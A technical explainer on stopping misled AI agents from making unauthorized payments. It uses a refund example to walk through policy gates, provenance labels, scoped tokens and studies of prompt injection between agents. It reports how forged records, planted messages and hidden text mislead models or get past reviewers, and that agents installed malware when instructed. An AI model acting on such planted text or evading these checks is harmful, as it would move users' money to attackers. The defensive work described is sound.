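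Third-party caveats let the message wait without making the permission long-lived. The queued macaroon could require a fresh discharge from the review service, valid for a few seconds. The payout worker would request the discharge after collecting the message, and the review service would refuse if the account had closed or a staff member had withdrawn the approval. To use a stolen copy of the message, a thief would have to authenticate to the review service as the payout worker. Refunds would stop whenever the review service was down, so this design loses part of the benefit of offline verification.

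The worker should make this request immediately before it calls the payment provider, since revoking the token after that call doesn't reverse the payment. When it sets a refused message aside, it should mark the message as revoked so that an engineer doesn't later mistake it for an ordinary failure and resend it.

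## Checking each action before it takes effect

Signatures don't stop a customer from getting the $500 refund by falsely claiming that a manager agreed to it, because the agent worker and the review page did send the messages they signed. Suppose the customer's note also says the old card is closed and asks for the refund to go to `card_9999`. To stop the payment, the payout worker has to check it against facts the customer's text could not have influenced.

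### How often agents act on false messages from other agents

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models with access to a terminal would install malware. Seventeen did so when the instruction was in the prompt, 15 when it was in a poisoned document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. This suggests that models are more likely to follow an instruction from another agent than one in a document, but the difference is only three models, and all 18 date from July 2025 or earlier.

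Newer studies find that an attack's success depends heavily on which model reads the planted text. Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents, can hand part of a job to a cheaper sub-agent. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, gave both agents folders in which forged documents contradicted a genuine record. Each forgery was visibly older than the record it was supposed to correct and lacked the reference line found in genuine records. With one set of forgeries, Claude Code's main model, Opus 5, accepted the false claim in 1 of 180 runs when it read the files itself. When the cheaper Haiku 4.5 read them and reported back, Opus 5 accepted the claim in 75 of 180 runs. It never accepted the claim when the sub-agent was a second copy of Opus 5.

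Part of the explanation is that Haiku's reports often left out the warning signs. Opus 5 pointed out the missing reference every time it opened a forged file, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180 runs, and Opus 5 still accepted the false claim in 21 of those 96. The models resisted explicit orders in planted text wherever Wang and Mannby tested this, but were fooled by text that looked like a record. A customer's claim that a manager has agreed to $500 is closer to a false record than to an order.

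Wang and Mannby also built chains in which a final model saw only a misled worker's report. Five models repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 trials. They had no other information, so this reflects a lack of evidence more than poor judgment. When the researchers added the original record, none of 780 answers was wrong.

Other studies from September and October 2026 measure different things, so their rates aren't directly comparable:

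- Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, gave one of four sub-agents a risky goal. When another sub-agent contradicted the risky advice, the main agent still acted on it in 72% of cases on average. Such conflicts were uncommon, and only 760 of 27,826 runs ended this way. Swapping the labels that showed which model family each sub-agent belonged to nearly tripled how often the main agent obtained the risky response.
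- Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, had someone other than the user ask the agent to change the task, for instance by emailing a different password. Across 16 models, this made agents fail about 42% of the tasks they had previously passed. The strongest models lost more, about 55%.
- *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injections passed between agents succeeded 31% of the time in a six-agent system.

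The refund most closely resembles the cases in *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026), where the attacker is a legitimate participant who breaks no cryptography and sends only messages the protocol accepts. In 975 pairs of business tasks, the attacker's message achieved its immediate aim, such as getting a service selected, often in 90% or more of runs. Between 7% and 100% of those successes changed the outcome of the task, depending on the protocol, the kind of attack and the model. Later agents sometimes checked the evidence and stopped the attack. The study simulated the business consequences, and its judge of disputed outcomes used the same model as the agents.

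Production software has the same weakness. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found 4,174 automated workflows on GitHub that an outsider could hijack through ordinary text such as a comment. An agent may well notice a false note, but the shop can't rely on that to protect a $5,000 key.

### A gate that the model can't change

Liu and colleagues put the missing condition in a short formula:

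```text
authorized use = valid message AND allowed action
```

A signature helps establish the left-hand condition, and a *policy enforcement point* enforces the right-hand one. It runs outside the model, intercepts each proposed action and allows or refuses it. A separate program, the *policy decision point*, may make the decision by comparing the action with a set of rules called the policy. The enforcement point works only if every action passes through it. In the shop, it belongs in the payout worker, next to the payment key. If it were in the agent worker instead, anyone who could write to the last queue could bypass it.

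The policy also has to come from a source the attacker can't change, unlike the original payload's `limit`, which traveled with the request it was meant to restrict. The payout worker should take the limit from the shop's settings and the card from the order record, or both from a verified transaction token.

No model should write the policy. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) calls a design circular if the model supplies its own limits, because the text that corrupts the request could also corrupt the limits. The rule also covers indirect influence on the policy. For example, if a model read customer emails every night and updated the list of verified cards, a planted email could add the attacker's card hours before the attack. Mellafe Zuvic therefore excludes model output from every stage, including drafting rules in advance, and requires the policy to stay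 fixed for the whole conversation.

Hagverdiyev (2026) tested such a gate in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, using requests that models made after reading planted text. He recorded each request and submitted it under both a broad permission and permissions limited to the task, so that changes in a model's behavior between runs could not affect the comparison. Five small models made 6,374 valid requests, of which 2,054 went beyond the task. Under the broad permission, 1,649 of these took effect, or 9% to 38% of each model's requests. Under the limited permissions, none did, and the gate refused no legitimate request.

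The gate didn't make the models harder to mislead. Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions by hand for each of 128 scenarios, so the experiment shows that good limits hold but doesn't show that someone can find good limits for a new task. After a refusal, Mistral 7B continued safely in only 54% of cases, while Qwen3 4B always did.

### What three agent toolkits check by default

Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of the agent frameworks LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe, to find out whether they have such a gate. The gate would check the actual values in a tool call after the model proposes it and before it runs, and refuse the call if the check fails.

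All three restrict which tools are *exposed* to an agent, but by default none of them *authorizes* each call by checking whether it is allowed. If the shop gives its agent the tool `pay_refund`, the framework may confirm that the tool exists and that `payee` is text. A call with `payee` set to `card_9999` passes both checks, whether or not that payment is allowed.

In LangGraph, the standard code looks up the tool by name, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but these can't be relied on to block it. LlamaIndex works similarly. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex sends it an error message but raises no security alert. Stripe's toolkit lets developers choose the permitted actions and use a key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and currency that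 the model supplies.

Mellafe Zuvic presents these as design choices that leave authorization to the developer, not as vulnerabilities. LangChain and LlamaIndex both let developers add human approval. A developer who adds no authorization check has created a confused deputy. The audit covered particular versions from before June 2026 and excluded the server that Stripe runs itself, which may apply further checks.

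### ScopeGate's checks in order

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote a gate called ScopeGate. For the refund, its logic comes down to this:

```python
def decide(call, refund_number, policy):
    try:
        rule = policy.get(call.tool)
        if rule is None:
            return deny("scope")
        if call.args["payee"] not in rule.payees:
            return deny("authorization")
        amount = call.args["amount"]
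        if not (isfinite(amount) and 0 <= amount <= rule.ceiling):
            return deny("money")
        if not refund_number:
            return deny("idempotency")
        return allow()
    except Exception:
        return deny("error")
```

The gate first rejects calls to any tool the policy doesn't list. It then compares restricted arguments with lists of permitted values, checks that the amount is a real number within the ceiling, and requires an idempotency key that the model didn't supply. A call goes ahead only if it passes every check, and an error counts as a rejection.

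The policy for `rf_3391` allows payment only to `card_7730`, up to $50. The payout worker has to look up the card using the order number that the intake service recorded, because if the model could choose the order, it could also choose which card gets paid.

| Call that the misled agent proposes | Result | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| $500 to `card_9999` | Refused | Authorization: not the card on the order |
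| $500 to `card_7730` | Refused | Money: above the ceiling |
| `NaN` to `card_7730` | Refused | Money: not a finite number |
| $50 to `card_7730`, no refund number | Refused | Idempotency: no key |
| $50 to `card_7730` for `rf_3391` | Allowed | Every check passes |

The third row covers a case that an earlier version of ScopeGate got wrong. `NaN` stands for "not a number", and any ordering comparison with it is false. A gate that refuses a payment when `amount > ceiling` therefore lets `NaN` through, and Python's standard JSON parser accepts the value by default. The corrected gate allows a payment only if the amount is within the range, which is false for `NaN`, so the payment is refused.

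The last row shows what the gate doesn't prevent, which is a customer getting $50 instead of $42, or $50 for an undamaged kettle. ScopeGate also checks that an idempotency key is present but not whether the shop has already used it, so the worker still needs its table of paid refunds. Its checks don't cover approval either, so the shop has to add a call to the review service, which also catches attempts to reuse an approval after a rollback.

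### How much the ScopeGate tests prove

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with a prewritten malicious call that would redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's standard code carried out the call against a simulated payment system, while ScopeGate refused it. Because the model's output was fixed, the test doesn't measure how often a model would make such a call.

Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion test of 27 models in which the planted text presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the task. Cheaper models suited to high-volume work attempted the action about 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for flagship models. Rates varied widely within both groups.

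| Test of ScopeGate | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to get around the checks, such as look-alike characters and wrong data types | None succeeded |
| 40 rounds with an attacking model that saw the reason for each refusal | It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and none succeeded |
| 10 legitimate calls | None refused |

These samples are small. A gate that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still have about a one in ten chance of passing the last test. The gate's author wrote the prepared attempts, and the attacking model had a limited number of tries. The gate's logic is simple enough that the zeros are believable for calls the policy describes well. It is still unknown how many legitimate calls the gate would wrongly refuse in a real shop, because that depends more on the policy than on the code.

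### Labels for values that came from untrusted text

A list of permitted payees works when a shop knows in advance who may receive money. An agent that pays household bills has no such list, since the user may name a new recipient at any time. It needs to distinguish a recipient the user named from one that appeared in a document.

A *provenance label* records where a value came from. If the shop added labels to the misled refund, the fields could look like this:

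```json
{
  "payee":  {"value": "card_9999", "from": ["customer_text"]},
  "amount": {"value": 500, "from": ["customer_text", "order_record"]},
  "notes":  {"value": "My old card is closed...", "from": ["customer_text"]}
}
```

The payout worker can now refuse to pay any card that appears only in customer text, and it needs no list to do so. Surapani and colleagues describe the decision as combining two records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the content behind the request came from. In the misled refund, the chain of authority is intact, so only the second record shows the problem.

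Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, published in November, built a gate that uses such labels. A payment passes through it as follows:

1. The agent proposes a call and declares its purpose, such as paying a bill.
2. The policy engine checks that the purpose is permitted for this tool, that the agent has taken any required earlier steps, and that it doesn't already hold a permission the policy forbids it to combine with this one.
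3. For each protected argument, such as the recipient, the engine looks for the value in trusted context: the user's request and the fields that the policy's author has marked as trusted. If the value appears only in untrusted text, the engine refuses the call.
4. If everything passes, the engine signs a token for this one action. In the authors' banking example, the token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.
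5. A separate gateway verifies the token and forwards the call to the tool.

The purpose the model declares may be false, so the declaration proves nothing by itself. It only prevents the agent from using a token for a purpose other than the declared one. Checking whether an argument's value appears in trusted context also works better for some arguments than others. A card number is unlikely to appear there by accident, but the number 50 could appear for many reasons, so the amount still needs an upper limit.

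Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two standard collections of prompt injection tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Ordinary tasks lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3 of 97 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7 of 97 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 2 of 51 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 1 of 51 |

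"Lost" means the net drop in completed tasks when there was no attack. The gate stopped some legitimate work because a step was missing or a protected value had no trusted source. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of one or two tasks means little. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies before the test, but they could see the descriptions of the users' tasks, which gave the policies an advantage they wouldn't have in a live system.

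AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after each refusal and, by default, isolates the agent after three in a row. If the shop uses one agent worker for all customers, a customer who planted text that led to three refused payments in a row might stop refunds for everyone else. Using a separate agent identity for each task would confine the damage to that task.

### How labels disappear

Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because an injected value arrived through an unlabeled field, which the gate can miss even when its code runs correctly. Others exploited arguments that the policy didn't protect, or targeted the agent's written output rather than a tool.

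In the shop, labels can be lost at several points. If the agent worker puts them in a message attribute, a service that copies only the message body drops them, along with any signature stored there. If the checkpoint store saves values without their labels, the labels are gone when the run resumes. AgentCap doesn't yet track labels through persistent memory or across sessions.

Summaries are harder to handle because they create new text. Suppose the agent worker condenses the notes to "Manager approved $500, new card on file" and saves this as a separate field. A trusted service wrote that field, so a carelessly written program would label the service as its origin. A signature would make things worse by confirming the wrong origin. A summary can also omit a warning, as Haiku's reports did in almost half of Wang and Mannby's runs.

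The safe default is to treat an unlabeled value as untrusted and to give everything a model writes the labels of everything it read. The service that attaches the labels should sign them together with the values, so that nobody can change a label to a more trusted one while the value is in the queue. But labels spread quickly under this default. Once the model has read the customer's notes, every amount it proposes carries the label `customer_text`, and a gate that refused all such amounts would refuse every refund. The shop can instead use the label to choose how to handle each value. The payout worker could refuse a payee labeled `customer_text`, because the order record supplies the card, and accept an amount with that label only if it is within the ceiling and a person has approved it.

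The label still has to be enforced even when the model can see it. Fendley and colleagues hijacked some workflows that already placed outside text in a marked section with a warning that it was untrusted.

Liu and colleagues tested a gate that attaches restrictions to messages and checks them at later hand-offs. For example, the gate can let an agent use another agent's result as information but not as authorization for an action. On 195 pairs of finance tasks, the gate reduced the share of attacks that achieved their immediate aim from 86% to 54%, and the share of those successes that changed the outcome from 66% to 31%. The share of task pairs that ran to completion also fell, from nearly 100% to 95% overall and to 77% in the worst category. Unlike AgentCap's policies, this gate used a model to judge unclear cases, which may explain some of the attacks it missed.

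Records of origin also help after an incident. Liu and colleagues had a model identify the agent responsible for each harmful run. On a measure that penalizes both missed culprits and false accusations, the model scored 30% with the protocols' own logs and 96% with logs that also linked each message to the agent that used it and to the result.

### Deriving the limits from the user's request

A fixed policy may allow a bill payment of up to $500 when the user asked for $100. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose PAuth, which derives the limits from each request. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance at Citi from a bank account at Chase:

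1. The user signs the text of the request, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. Each bank has its own language model translate the request into a short program. This model sees only the request and the descriptions of the available tools, so text planted elsewhere can't reach it.
3. Ordinary code extracts from the program the one call that this bank should expect. For Chase, it is a transfer to the Citi account of the Citi balance divided by four.
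4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed *envelope* that also records which call produced the number.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, divides by four and compares the result with the request.

If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user before acting. An envelope is the opposite of an untrusted label because it proves that a value came from the right source. A value that arrives without one is not trusted.

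Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that deviated from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634. It let all 100 tasks through, but only after the researchers had rewritten the vague ones. With the original wording, it sent 29 back to the user, typically because the request pointed to a file or left out a detail such as a time. The translation cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model.

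The guarantee assumes that the banks' models translate correctly, that each server reports its own data accurately, and that users read their requests carefully before signing. Every server involved can also read the request. PAuth doesn't stop an agent from repeating a permitted call in another session, so a payment service still has to detect duplicates.

Another limit is that PAuth treats the user's request as the source of authority. In the kettle refund the user is the customer, so a signed request for $500 would authorize a $500 refund. The shop would have to use the staff member's instruction as the task and also keep its own ceiling on refunds. Sharma and colleagues describe PAuth as a complement to such general rules within an organization. An instruction to "refund the price of the kettle in order `ord_5517`" would fit PAuth well, since the order service could sign the price. If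 the model has to decide how much to refund for a crack, the amount has no predictable source, so the decision goes back to a person.

### When nobody can write the rules in advance

The main objection to these gates is that people use agents for work they can't specify in advance. A manager who asks an agent to sort out a backlog of complaints doesn't know which orders, messages and payments that will involve. Rules strict enough to stop an attack may therefore block the work too, and loosening them to allow any task may also allow the attack.

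One reply is to write a policy for each task, but people won't do this by hand, so a model has to help, as in an earlier system called Progent. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared Progent with AgentCap on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. The two stopped attacks about equally well, but out of 97 ordinary tasks the agent completed 79 without protection, 76 with AgentCap and 66 with Progent. Progent's generated rules often limited an argument to values the model had foreseen, so the agent failed when it legitimately needed another. PAuth had similar trouble with vague requests, though it asked the user instead of failing. A generated policy is also safe only if the model writes it before reading any untrusted text. If the agent revises its rules while working through the complaints, an attacker can use a complaint to change them.

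The other option is to ask a person whenever the rules don't settle the matter. This can handle any task, but the person may have to answer many questions. In Sharma and colleagues' collection, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. Someone who approved each call would also have to check intermediate values they had never asked about, and many users would turn on automatic approval instead.

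Approval also has technical gaps. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) confirmed 104 vulnerabilities in agents that load add-on skills. Eight of the agents had approval settings that applied to 89 of these vulnerabilities, but 31 remained exploitable. Fendley and colleagues describe how an attacker can get past an attentive reviewer by including text that the agent reads but the reviewer doesn't see, or by changing the content after the reviewer has checked it. The review page should therefore show the payment itself, with the card and price from the shop's records beside the agent's proposal, and tie the approval to those exact values. For the misled refund, the staff member would see "$500 to `card_9999`; order total $42, paid with `card_7730`".

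The objection is weaker for payments than for other work, because a rule for `pay_refund` doesn't have to predict the agent's task. However the agent arrives at a refund, the shop still wants it to go to the card on the order, at most once and within the ceiling. The shop can let the agent read complaints and draft replies freely, and keep strict checks on the few actions that move money or can't be undone. This works less well for an action such as sending an email, because the same message to the same address may be helpful in one task and a leak in another. For those actions the gate needs either the user's request or a person's approval, and the shop has to decide how many interruptions it will accept.
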